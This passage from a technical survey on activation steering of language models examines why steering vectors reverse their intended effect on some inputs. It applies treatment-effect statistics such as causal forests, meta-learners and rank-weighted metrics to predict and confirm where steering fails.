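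Using separate vectors also requires deciding which group each new input belongs to, and a wrong assignment can reverse the effect. In the toy dataset, applying the other group's vector to one of the seven has an effect of −0.89 instead of 2. Assignments would have to be right about 92% of the time for the seven to do better on average than with the shared mean. The three, which the shared mean barely helps, would gain if assignments were right more than a third of the time.

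Researchers don't have to choose between fully separate vectors and a single shared one. They can use a weighted average of the group's mean and the shared mean, with a weight on the group's mean of

τ² / (τ² + v/m)

where τ² is the typical squared distance between a group's true mean and the shared one, v is the average squared length of the noise in a single difference, and m is the number of pairs in the group. For a true mean 30 degrees from the shared one, with the same length and a norm ratio of 4, the weight is 0.31 with 25 pairs and 0.82 with 250. Small groups thus stay close to the shared vector until there is enough data to justify moving away from it.

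## Inputs on which steering has the opposite effect

A steering vector that promotes a behaviour on average can suppress it on many individual inputs. If mᵢ(α) is the logit difference for input i at strength α, the steering effect is

τᵢ = mᵢ(α) − mᵢ(0)

The average effect is the mean of τᵢ over the test inputs, and the share of reversed inputs is the fraction with a negative τᵢ. The table shows three invented vectors, each tested on ten inputs.

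| Vector | Steering effects | Average effect | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 on all ten | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5 on six, −2.5 on four | 0.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 9.5 on one, −0.5 on nine | 0.5 | 90% |

All three have the same average but differ in the share of reversed inputs. That share doesn't reflect the size of a reversal, so an effect of −0.5 counts the same as one of −2.5. A reversal may also leave the answer unchanged. For example, an effect of −1 on an input with a logit difference of 4 leaves a difference of 3, which still strongly favors the target answer.

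If the effects of steering follow a bell curve, the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite effect depends only on how large the standard deviation is relative to the average effect. The standard deviation is about half the average effect if the share is 3%, and 2.3 times the average if the share is one third.

### Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse steering input by input. They used 40 datasets, most with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and two models, Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They kept half of each dataset for testing. For each test question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit differences. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite effect on that input.

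The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative slopes. In easily steered datasets, such as one about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals, the slopes formed a single peak. In poorly steered ones, such as the short-sightedness dataset, they more often formed two clusters, and sometimes one cluster lay below zero. In several datasets, steering had the opposite effect on almost half of the inputs.

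A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to explain this. When Tan and colleagues searched the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same in almost every case. The overall pattern also held for other ranges of steering strength.

The answer format explained part of the variation between inputs. In some datasets, the model was easier to steer towards answer B, and in others towards A. For Yes/No questions, steering usually worked better towards Yes. These two factors accounted for much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

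This happened even though the training pairs had balanced answers, perhaps because the model's later layers respond to the vector by favouring one letter. Suppose a vector raises the target answer's logit relative to the other answer's by 0.5, and also raises B's logit relative to A's by 1. The total effect is 1.5 when B is the target and −0.5 when A is. If the test questions are balanced, steering has the opposite effect on half of them and the effects form two clusters, although the vector promotes the behaviour equally on every question. Running each question a second time with the letters swapped and averaging the two effects would recover the 0.5.

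The average slope for a dataset had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models, while the variance of the slopes had a correlation of only 0.47. The dataset thus seems to affect how steerable a behaviour is on average more than it affects how much the effect of steering varies between inputs.

### Braun's replication

In Braun's experiments on 36 behaviours, described earlier, steering at a strength of 1 had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and from 29% to 43% across the seven training prompt formats.

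In the six most steerable datasets, steering had the opposite effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs, even though the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the format. In the six least steerable, it had the opposite effect on about half of the inputs, and the average effect was negative with some formats.

Across individual questions, the effects of the vector built from the format with five worked examples were negatively rank-correlated with those of vectors built from many other formats. A question that one vector reverses may therefore respond normally to another vector for the same behaviour, so reversal depends on the combination of input and vector. Combining vectors from several formats might reduce reversals, but none of these results test that.

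### Newer models

Braun and colleagues list their use of a single model and multiple-choice questions as limitations. More recent work covers other models but mostly measures averages.

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors whose average effect was reversed. They steered the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using each head's mean difference for each of five concepts. They considered only heads that detected the concept well, which in most cases meant that a random positive activation had to score above a random negative one at least 85% of the time.

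For each of 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues picked out three heads where adding the vector suppressed the behaviour and subtracting it promoted the behaviour. In one Qwen head, the vector for wealth-seeking ranked positive activations above negative ones 97% of the time, but increasing the steering strength steadily reduced wealth-seeking. They searched for the strongest inversions, so their 45 examples show that such vectors exist but not how common they are.

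Belrose's theorem about the mean difference guarantees that steering raises a linear score of the concept where the vector is added. Later layers may not use that score in the expected way, so steering can still have the opposite effect. Torop and colleagues found that the inverted vectors usually moved later heads' activations away from the concept, even before the model had written anything. Changing the vector's sign corrects the average effect, but it would also reverse the effect on inputs that the original vector had moved the right way.

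*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts are "anti-steerable", but it uses the term for inputs whose logit difference barely moves at ordinary steering strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved it, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. Because these inputs are unresponsive rather than reversed, the figure isn't comparable with Braun's one third.

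### When the effect is negative

The linear approximation behind the toy dataset also shows what makes an input reversed at small strengths. Let h be the activation at the steered layer and gᵢ the gradient of input i's logit difference with respect to h. Expanding the logit difference around α = 0 gives

mᵢ(α) = mᵢ(0) + α v·gᵢ + ½α² vᵀHᵢv + …

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the vector is added at several token positions, gᵢ is the sum of the gradients at those positions. For small α, the squared term is negligible, which leaves

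τᵢ ≈ α v·gᵢ

Steering with a positive strength has the opposite effect on input i when v·gᵢ is negative, meaning the steering vector v and the gradient gᵢ are more than 90 degrees apart.

The average effect is about α v·ḡ, where ḡ is the average gradient. It is positive whenever v is within 90 degrees of ḡ, no matter how much the individual gradients differ in direction.

The formula also shows how two vectors can both work on average while helping different inputs. In the toy dataset, steering along (1, 0) helps the seven inputs and steering along (0, 1) helps the other three. Both average effects are positive (1.1 and 0.6), but the two effects are perfectly negatively correlated across inputs. The negative correlations between Braun's prompt formats could arise in the same way.

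We can learn little from this approximation about how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues point out that local linearity is a much weaker claim than the linear representation hypothesis, which requires one direction to work on every input. The effect of steering can be almost linear on each input even if the gradient differs between inputs.

### Disagreement and reversal are separate facts

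The activation differences determine the steering vector, and the gradients determine its effect. Either can vary without the other. In both of these invented datasets of ten inputs, the mean difference is (1, 0):

| Activation differences | Gradients | Directional agreement | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for all ten | (2, 0) for seven, (−1, 2) for three | 1 | 30% |
| (1, 3) for five, (1, −3) for five | (2, 0) for all ten | 0.32 | 0% |

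Disagreement between training examples implies that steering has the opposite effect on some inputs only if each example's difference resembles the gradient for the same input. In the first dataset, the examples agree perfectly, but steering still fails on three inputs. In the second, the examples look inconsistent, but the vector works equally well on all ten.

### Do the differences track the gradients?

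The original toy dataset assumes that each input's gradient is a positive multiple of its own activation difference. Under this assumption, steering has the opposite effect on an input exactly when its activation difference has a negative cosine similarity with the steering vector. Braun's results let us check whether this could explain the observed reversals.

In the least steerable datasets, a typical difference is more than four times as long as the mean difference s. At a norm ratio of 4, the total variance of the differences is about 15‖s‖², and their average component along s is ‖s‖. If these components follow a bell curve, almost no inputs would be reversed with the variance spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. For a third of inputs to be reversed, the variance along s would have to be about 5.4‖s‖², or 36% of the total. Even if all of the variance lay along s, only about 40% of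 inputs would be reversed, whereas Braun found about half.

This makes it unlikely that the differences alone explain the reversals. The gradients probably vary in ways that the differences don't capture.

Average effects support the same conclusion. If every gradient were the same positive multiple c of the input's difference, the average effect of steering along s would be c‖s‖² per unit of strength, which can't be negative. Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors contradict this for individual attention heads. The negative averages in Braun's least steerable datasets are weaker evidence, because some training formats differed from the test format and an average near zero can be negative by chance.

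If the average gradient for each behaviour pointed along that behaviour's mean difference, the cosine between two behaviours' vectors should largely determine how steering with one affects the other. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured the cosine and the effect for every ordered pair of seven behaviours, at seven depths in four models, with a push of the same relative size each time. Over the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.29. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04, which was not statistically significant.

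The vectors therefore give some information about the sign of the effect, but very little about its size. This weakness may come partly from pooling layers that respond very differently, since the average absolute effect was at least twice as large at one depth as at any other. The push was also a fifth of the typical activation length, which may be too large for the linear approximation to hold.

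A table in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* suggests a similar mismatch. For each of seven datasets, it lists the vector with the highest direction accuracy, which is apparently the share of inputs that moved the intended way. For six of the datasets, the best vector came from a different dataset, and one of these vectors had a cosine of −0.42 with the dataset's own vector. Even the best vectors were only 66% to 77% accurate.

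The differences carry some information about the gradients, since datasets with higher directional agreement have fewer reversed inputs. But the toy dataset's effects on the groups of seven and three are best read as measures of how closely the steering direction aligns with each group's differences. Whether steering has the opposite effect on the group of three has to be measured.

A direct test would take little compute. For each question, running the model on the positive and negative texts gives the difference δᵢ, and one backward pass on the plain question gives the gradient gᵢ. Comparing the signs of v·δᵢ and v·gᵢ over a few hundred questions would show how often the differences identify the reversed inputs.

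### Too much strength

An input can also appear reversed because the vector is too strong. Suppose the effect at strength α is α − 0.25α². The effect rises from 0.75 at strength 1 to a peak of 1 at strength 2, then falls to 0 at strength 4 and −3 at strength 6. Testing at a lower strength would show that the direction is right for this input.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found this rise and fall in free text. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the responses. Expression of most traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The peak came earlier for personality traits than for formatting. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the peak also depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits most inputs may be past the peak for some. Repeating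 the measurement at a few smaller strengths would identify these cases.

### Ceilings and scoring

A probability near 1 can fall much further than it can rise, which can hide positive steering effects. Logit differences are therefore better than probabilities for counting reversals.

Scores for free text usually have a ceiling, and when they do, random sampling can produce apparent reversals. Suppose steering has no effect, and each response gets the maximum score of 4 with probability 0.8 and a score of 3 otherwise. If researchers sample one response with steering and one without, the score falls for 16% of prompts by chance. Averaging several responses per prompt would reduce these false reversals.

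If a judge rates only how much of a behaviour is present, a neutral response and one that shows the opposite behaviour may both get zero, so a change from neutral to opposite would go unnoticed. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) scores the two separately for this reason.

### Disruption

Almost any large change to the activations can disrupt the model, whatever its direction. Suppose a vector only makes the model less certain, shrinking every logit difference by 20%. If an input's logit difference in favor of the target answer is 4, it falls to 3.2, and steering appears to have the opposite effect. If it is −4, it rises to −3.2, and steering appears to work. This disruption could partly explain Im and Li's result that the mean difference lowered the target answer's probability on questions where the model already preferred that answer.

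Steering in both directions helps to separate disruption from the effect of the direction itself:

- direction-dependent part: ½[m(α) − m(−α)]
- shared part: ½[m(α) + m(−α)] − m(0)

If the vector only shrinks logit differences, the direction-dependent part of its effect is zero. Tan and colleagues fit their slopes to matching positive and negative strengths, so the shared part, which is the same for both signs, cancels out. Symmetric disruption therefore can't explain the reversals they found. Braun's measure uses only a strength of 1, so it includes both parts.

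Raj's experiment on free text shows why the distinction matters. For three behaviours, Raj steered the four models in both directions on 24 prompts each, and a language model scored the responses from 0 to 4. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas above to the average scores.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards | Direction-dependent part | Shared part |
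|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it on average. The part of the effect that depends on direction increased refusal, but a larger decrease common to both directions outweighed it. Hallucination increased equally in both directions, as it might if steering made the model less accurate. The split between direction-dependent and shared effects is approximate, because Raj chose the strengths for the two directions separately. These results are also averages over prompts, so they don't give the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite effect.

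### What a random vector would do

At small strengths, a random vector has a 50% chance of reversing any given input, because v and −v are equally likely. The baseline for the share of reversed inputs is therefore 50%. The vectors for Braun's least steerable datasets do no better than random vectors at moving inputs in the intended direction.

Raj compared learned vectors with random ones of the same length at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, using 20 random vectors for each. The learned vectors shifted the target answer's probability by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random vectors' average shift was close to zero. Vectors computed after randomly swapping the positive and negative texts also had almost no average effect.

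These controls show that the learned directions matter, but an average effect near zero could also result from large positive and negative effects cancelling out. Researchers would need to compare the full distributions of effects for learned and random vectors to find out how much of the variation between inputs is specific to the learned direction. If a random vector of equal length produced an equally wide spread, much of the variation would reflect the model's general sensitivity to added vectors, and a better estimate of the behaviour's direction might not remove it.

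## Using treatment-effect methods to find where steering fails

Running every test input with and without a steering vector shows which inputs the vector pushes the wrong way, but not what those inputs have in common or which new inputs will react the same way. Medicine, economics and marketing face the same problem with drugs, job programmes and adverts that help some people and harm others. Statisticians have developed methods for estimating these differences, which they call heterogeneous treatment effects. Most of these methods become much simpler for steering, because a model can process the same input both with and without the vector.

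### Potential outcomes

In this framework, each unit i, such as a patient, has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) without it. The treatment effect on that unit is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). For steering, the unit is an input, the treatment is a particular vector at a particular layer and strength, and the outcome might be the logit difference. The treatment effect is the steering effect τᵢ.

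The conditional average effect is the mean effect among units that share the features x:

τ(x) = average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) among units with Xᵢ = x

The features could be a question's topic, its length or the position of the desired answer. With no features, τ(x) is the overall average effect, and each added feature makes it more specific. *Modified Causal Forest* (Lechner and Mareckova, 2022) estimates effects for the whole population, for groups chosen in advance and for units that share every recorded feature. It also allows more than two treatments. In steering, researchers could count the mean difference and the geometric median as two treatments and estimate which works better on which inputs.

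The framework assumes that treating one unit doesn't change another unit's outcome. This holds for separate runs of a model, but not for the turns of one conversation, where a steered reply becomes part of the next input. In that case, the unit should be the whole conversation.

### Each input can be its own control

A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes stays unknown. Wager and Athey (2015) point out in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that researchers therefore can't train a model on individual effects, and generally can't check predicted effects against true ones in a test set. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing average outcomes between treated and untreated people.

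Averages reveal little about how many people a treatment harms. Suppose a model gives the target answer on 40% of inputs without steering and 60% with it, with the two rates measured on separate sets of inputs. Steering may have harmed no inputs, or it may have switched 40% of them away from the target answer and the other 60% to it. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the share harmed. Features can narrow these bounds, but the upper and lower bounds are equal only if, for almost every combination of features, either the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it is certain.

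Logits satisfy that condition because the complete input determines them, apart from rounding error. Researchers can run each input with and without steering and count the reversals, so they don't need the bounds.

Running each input both with and without steering also gives a more precise estimate of the average effect. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 3 across inputs, with or without steering, and the steering effect has a standard deviation of 2. Steering a random half of 250 inputs and comparing the halves estimates the average effect with a standard error of 0.38. Running all 250 inputs both ways reduces the standard error to 0.13, and the split design would need nine times as many inputs to match that.

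Effects are harder to measure in generated text because random sampling produces the false reversals described earlier. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces this noise, but slowly. With 20 steered and 20 unsteered responses and a behaviour that appears in about half of them, the estimated effect on one prompt still has a standard error of 0.16.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compare steered and unsteered responses that share a scenario, language, context and random seed. A shared seed can remove some noise, but once the two responses differ by a token, later random draws apply to different texts.

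### Causal trees and forests

A causal tree divides units into groups, called leaves, by asking a series of questions about their features. In each leaf, it subtracts the average outcome of the untreated units from that of the treated ones. To choose each question, the algorithm tries many possible splits and scores them by

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)² × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two new groups and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are their estimated effects. The score is high when the effects differ and the groups have similar sizes. A causal forest, the method Wager and Athey introduced, builds many such trees on random subsamples and averages their estimates.

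Searching for groups that respond differently exaggerates the differences found. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) illustrates this with two groups, L and R, and a rule that splits them only if the average for L exceeds the average for R by more than a threshold. Suppose the groups respond equally, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.3, and the threshold is also 0.3. The rule will split the groups 16% of the time, and in those cases the estimated difference will average 0.46.

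Their remedy, honest estimation, chooses the splits on one part of the data and estimates the effects on another. A split may still arise by chance, but the second part of the data will show no difference on average between the two sides of such a split.

Honesty can reduce accuracy because each step has less data. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, consider a treatment that helps half the population and harms the other half equally, where only one of many features separates the halves. If an honest tree with one split picks that feature 70% of the time, its estimates average 70% of the true effects, because splitting on any other feature gives an average estimate of zero. A tree that uses all the data for both steps picks the right feature more often. In this example, its overall bias is never larger than the honest tree's, even though it exaggerates the effects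 when it splits correctly. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, forests with honest estimation needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests without it.

### What the methods become when both outcomes are known

Meta-learners, another family of methods, turn any prediction algorithm into an estimator of τ(x). *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) describes the T-learner and S-learner and introduces the X-learner. A newer comparison on data from two large trials, *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), also includes the DR-learner. The table shows how each method works in an ordinary trial and what it reduces to when researchers have both outcomes for every unit.

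| Method | One outcome per unit | Both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tree | Compares treated and untreated units in each leaf | An ordinary regression tree that predicts τᵢ |
| Causal forest | Averages many causal trees | An ordinary random forest that predicts τᵢ |
| T-learner | Fits separate models to treated and untreated units and subtracts their predictions | With linear least squares, the same as regressing τᵢ on the features |
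| S-learner | Fits one model that has the treatment as an extra feature | Unnecessary, since a model can predict τᵢ directly |
| X-learner | Estimates each unit's missing outcome, then regresses the resulting effects on the features | Regression of the actual τᵢ on the features |
| DR-learner | Uses each unit's probability of treatment to correct for differences between the groups | Nothing to correct, since every unit is in both groups |

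A causal tree reduces exactly to an ordinary regression tree on the τᵢ when every unit has both outcomes. The difference between the two average outcomes in a leaf is then the average of the τᵢ, and the splitting score is the drop in variance that a regression tree maximizes.

Künzel and colleagues mention the same shortcut, writing that if individual effects were observable, one could regress them on the features. The X-learner approximates this regression by filling in the missing outcomes with predictions.

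Their example of a constant effect shows why direct regression is better. The untreated outcome jumps at certain values of a feature, and the treatment adds 1 everywhere. With few treated units, the T-learner fits a straight line to their outcomes and a line with jumps to the untreated ones. Subtracting one fit from the other gives an estimated effect with jumps that the true effect doesn't have. When both outcomes are available for each unit, subtracting one from the other removes the jumps before any model is fitted.

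Researchers can therefore start looking for failures by regressing τᵢ on a few features, or by using a random forest if they expect the features to combine in complicated ways. They can also train a classifier to predict whether τᵢ is negative, because a conditional average can hide reversals just as an overall average can.

Researchers can also choose between methods by testing them. Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend deciding empirically whether to use honest estimation, which has to be done indirectly in an ordinary trial. For steering, researchers can predict the effects on new inputs with each method, measure those effects and compare the errors.

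### Features fixed before steering

Athey and Imbens require features that the treatment can't affect, which rules out the length or coherence of the steered response. A question's topic, length and answer format qualify, as does the activation at the steered layer before the steering vector is added.

Filtering on steered responses can hide failures. Suppose the vector makes the responses to many health questions incoherent, and researchers discard those responses before comparing topics. The remaining health questions are those the vector hardly disturbed, so health will look like a safe topic.

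A useful feature also has to be available in deployment, and the position of the desired answer may not be. In a test set, researchers know which option shows the target behaviour. For a new question, the system would have to identify that option before it could use its position.

With 250 inputs and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a flexible model will easily overfit. Even with far more data, simple models can do better. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to renew financial-aid applications in an experiment with over 53,000 students. Targeting reminders with a simple logistic model, based on each student's predicted chance of applying without one, worked substantially better than targeting them with a causal forest.

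### A false link between baseline and effect

The outcome without steering may help predict where steering works, but inputs where the behaviour is rare won't necessarily gain the most, even though they have the most room to improve. Athey and colleagues tested targeting students by how likely they were to apply without encouragement. Targeting those least likely to apply did very poorly, and the best policy prioritised students with intermediate chances. Weak encouragement seems to have helped most when a student was already fairly close to applying. Steering might work similarly on multiple-choice questions, where a small change in the logits matters most when the model is undecided.

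Noise in the baseline can create a correlation between the baseline and the estimated effect even when steering does nothing. Suppose every prompt produces the behaviour with probability 0.5, with or without steering, and researchers sample ten responses per prompt in each condition. A prompt that happens to show the behaviour in seven unsteered responses will show it in five steered ones on average, so steering appears to lower the rate by 0.2. If a prompt shows it in only three unsteered responses, steering appears to raise the rate by 0.2. The resulting correlation across prompts is −0.71.

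The error arises because the same noisy measurement serves as the baseline and is also subtracted to compute the effect. If noise makes up 20% of the variance in the measured baselines, the error adds −0.2 to the slope of effect on baseline.

To keep errors in the baseline and the effect independent, researchers can use one batch of unsteered responses to measure the baseline and a second batch to calculate the effect. They can also predict a prompt's baseline from its other features, as long as they train the prediction model on other prompts. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) lists grouping by predicted baseline, known as endogenous stratification, as one option.

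Logits have no sampling noise, but wording can cause a similar problem. If an unusual phrase raises a question's unsteered logit difference and loses its influence under steering, the question will seem to respond badly in general, when perhaps only this wording does. Measuring the baseline with one wording and the effect with another would separate the phrase's influence from the question's general response to steering.

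### Confirming a group on new inputs

Wager and Athey describe a common fear that researchers will search through subgroups for extreme effects and report only those. Clinical trials therefore have to name their subgroups in advance. Steering has the same problem, even though we can run the model on each input with and without steering, because the test inputs are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive.

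Suppose researchers compare steering effects across 20 unrelated features, none of which changes the effect. The chance that at least one difference is significant at the usual 5% level is 64%, and the largest difference will typically be about 2.1 standard errors from zero.

Steering studies often test a vector on questions that weren't used to compute it, which guards against an inflated average effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for instance, computes a direction from 200 questions and steers on 617 others. A study of groups where steering fails needs at least one more set, because researchers who searched the 617 questions for such groups would need new questions to confirm what they found.

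Bonás and colleagues' study of unsafe tool use is a good model for most of this, although it measures average effects. They used 35 scenarios to estimate directions, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept related requests, their translations and repeated responses in the same set. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families of related scenarios, and they adjusted their main comparisons for the number of tests.

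Treating variants of the same question as independent makes results look too precise. If 250 questions are five variants each of 50 templates, and the effects within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the average effect is about 1.5 times what the formula for independent samples gives.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers search one set of questions and find that steering seems to work worse when the desired answer is option B. They then test this on 250 new questions, half with A as the desired answer and half with B. The steering effects have a standard deviation of 1.4 in each group. All the numbers here are invented.

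| Desired answer | Inputs | Average effect (standard error) | Reversed inputs | Share reversed (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 | 1.8 (0.13) | 13 | 10% (2.7 points) |
| B | 125 | 0.2 (0.13) | 62 | 50% (4.5 points) |
| All | 250 | 1.0 (0.09) | 75 | 30% (2.6 points) |

The average effects differ by 1.6, with a standard error of 0.18, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.25 to 1.95. If this had been one of 20 comparisons on the new questions, a Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% significance level by 20. The difference would still be significant, because it would need to exceed only 0.53. A rarer feature, one that applied to only 25 of the 250 questions, would be harder to confirm because the difference would have to exceed 0.89.

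The reversals suggest steering only the A questions, even though the average effect is positive in both groups. The effect on every B question is then zero. The share of reversed inputs falls from 30% to 5%, while the average gain over all 250 questions falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The loss of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.06, so it may be close to zero.

This policy also gives up gains. If the reversed B questions lose 1.0 on average, the other 63 must gain about 1.4, and the policy removes both the losses and the gains. It is worthwhile only if a reversal does more harm than an equally large improvement does good, or if the average gain on B is too small to matter. The policy also leaves 13 reversed A questions, which can't be identified from the position of the answer.

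The gap between A and B may come from the preference for particular answer letters described earlier. If so, correcting for the letter may be better than leaving half the questions unsteered.

### Sorted groups and ranking metrics

A forest with many features predicts an effect for each input instead of giving a simple rule. *Generic Machine Learning Inference* introduced sorted group average effects, which test such predictions. Researchers sort new inputs by predicted effect, divide them into equal-sized groups and calculate the average effect in each.

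With 250 inputs in five groups, each group's average has a standard error of about 0.2 if the standard deviation within groups is again 1.4. If the predictions are useful, the averages should rise from the lowest group to the highest. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) provides standard errors that don't assume this rise, so the results can show that the model's predictions are wrong. For steering, the share of reversed inputs in each group is also worth reporting.

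The result can depend on which inputs land in which half of the data. Researchers can repeat the split many times and average the results, but the repetitions share data, so they aren't independent. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves a central limit theorem for such averages, which allows valid confidence intervals.

Other metrics score the whole ranking with one number. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from the curve

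TOC(u) = average effect among the top share u of the ranking − average effect among all inputs

A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of this curve over u. With equal weights, it is the area under the curve, called AUTOC. With weights proportional to u, it is the Qini coefficient, a metric from marketing. AUTOC depends strongly on the first few inputs in the ranking, while the Qini coefficient treats the two ends of the ranking symmetrically. Both are zero if the ranking is unrelated to the effects.

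In the invented example, ranking the A questions first gives TOC(0.5) = 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. With ties in random order, AUTOC is 0.55 and the Qini coefficient is 0.2. To find failures, researchers could instead rank inputs by predicted risk and use reversal as the outcome. Half of the B questions are reversed, compared with 30% of all questions, so ranking the B questions first gives a TOC(0.5) of 20 percentage points.

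In a trial, RATE requires a noisy substitute for each individual effect. Suppose an input's outcome is 4 without steering and 5 with it, and the trial steers each input with 50% probability. The simplest substitute is then 10 if the input is steered and −8 if it isn't. These average to the true effect of 1, but the noise only averages out over many inputs. When researchers run the input both with and without steering, they can use the true effect directly.

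Researchers have to fix the ranking before they see the test outcomes. Even then, they may not detect varying effects with it. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence of varying effects in two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, but robust evidence in a marketing trial.

### Placebo vectors

A confirmed group might have little to do with the target behaviour. The model may be more sensitive to any added vector when the desired answer is in a certain position. Running the same 250 questions with random vectors of the same length would test this.

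At small strengths, the gap between the A and B questions averages close to zero over many random vectors whatever the model does, so the useful measure is the spread of the gaps. If gaps from random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a gap of 1.6 from the learned vector is specific to that vector. If the standard deviation is 1.5, many random vectors separate A from B just as strongly.

The number of placebo vectors limits how small this test's p-value can be. If the learned vector has a larger gap than each of 20 random vectors, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. With 99 random vectors, it could be as low as 1%.

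Besides random vectors, a placebo can be an intervention at another token position or a text with a different meaning. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on Gemma 3 at two neighbouring token positions. They disturbed the activations by similar amounts but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the difference. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), the intervention is a text tag that states low confidence in the reasoning so far, and the control is a tag with identical syntax that states high confidence. Four models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with the low-confidence tag than with the control. Both papers compare average effects, but researchers could make the same comparisons separately for each group of inputs.

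### Has anyone applied causal forests to steering?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use causal forests to find the inputs on which steering fails. The closest work on steered models either trains failure predictors without causal forests or studies a different kind of variation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), for example, measures how steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours in three models. It forecasts which behaviours will change and in which direction, but not which inputs steering will fail on.

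The shared vocabulary can be confusing. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes contrastive prompts as a randomised trial and calls the strength of the steering vector the treatment effect. This quantity measures the difference between two sets of activations rather than a change in the model's output.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) combine steering with conditional average effects in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, but the treatment is the steered text and the outcome is a human response. They steer a model to write versions of a comment that differ in one feature, such as a marker of civility. Researchers could then show the versions to readers and estimate how the feature changes readers' judgements.

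The missing-outcome problem returns in that setting, since someone who has read one version can't react to another as if for the first time. Steering may also change other properties of the text, so the analysis has to control for them. But you can usually tell which version a text is from a detailed numerical summary of it, which leaves no comparable texts in the other group. Feldman and colleagues remove the information about the treatment from the summary before estimating effects, and this made the estimates more accurate in partly simulated data. Someone who studies the model's own responses can avoid both difficulties by running the same prompt twice.

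## Predicting failure and steering only some inputs

Measuring steering effects shows where a vector failed on past inputs. To avoid failures on new inputs, a system has to predict them, preferably before the model finishes its response, and then adjust or skip the usual steering. Researchers have built predictors and selective steering methods, but most of them predict how a response will turn out rather than how steering will change it.

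### Bad outcomes and bad effects

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) provides data that show the difference. It steered a model towards declining to answer questions, and ran the same 400 questions with and without steering. The remaining counts in this table follow from the totals and transitions it reports:

| | Declines with steering | Answers with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines without steering | 119 | 13 | 132 |
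| Answers without steering | 197 | 71 | 268 |
| Total | 316 | 84 | 400 |

Suppose the model should decline all 400 questions. A perfect predictor of bad outcomes under steering would flag 84 of them, but steering caused the bad outcome on only 13. The model would have answered the other 71 even without steering. The 13 need no steering, while the 71 may need stronger steering or a different vector, and predicting outcomes under steering doesn't distinguish the two groups.

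With a graded outcome, steering can have a good effect and still leave a bad outcome, such as when it raises a logit difference from −3 to −2. The outcome can also be good despite a bad effect, such as when steering lowers the difference from 5 to 3.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues trained a classifier called SteerBoost on their ASTEER dataset. It predicts whether a steered response will be under-steered, successful or over-steered, using activations from the start of the response:

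1. Add the steering vector and let the model write six tokens.
2. Run the model without the vector on the same prompt and the same six tokens.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at four of the tokens and seven layers. The features include the size of the change and its cosine similarity with the steering vector.
4. Give these features, along with the vector's length and strength, to an ensemble of decision trees.

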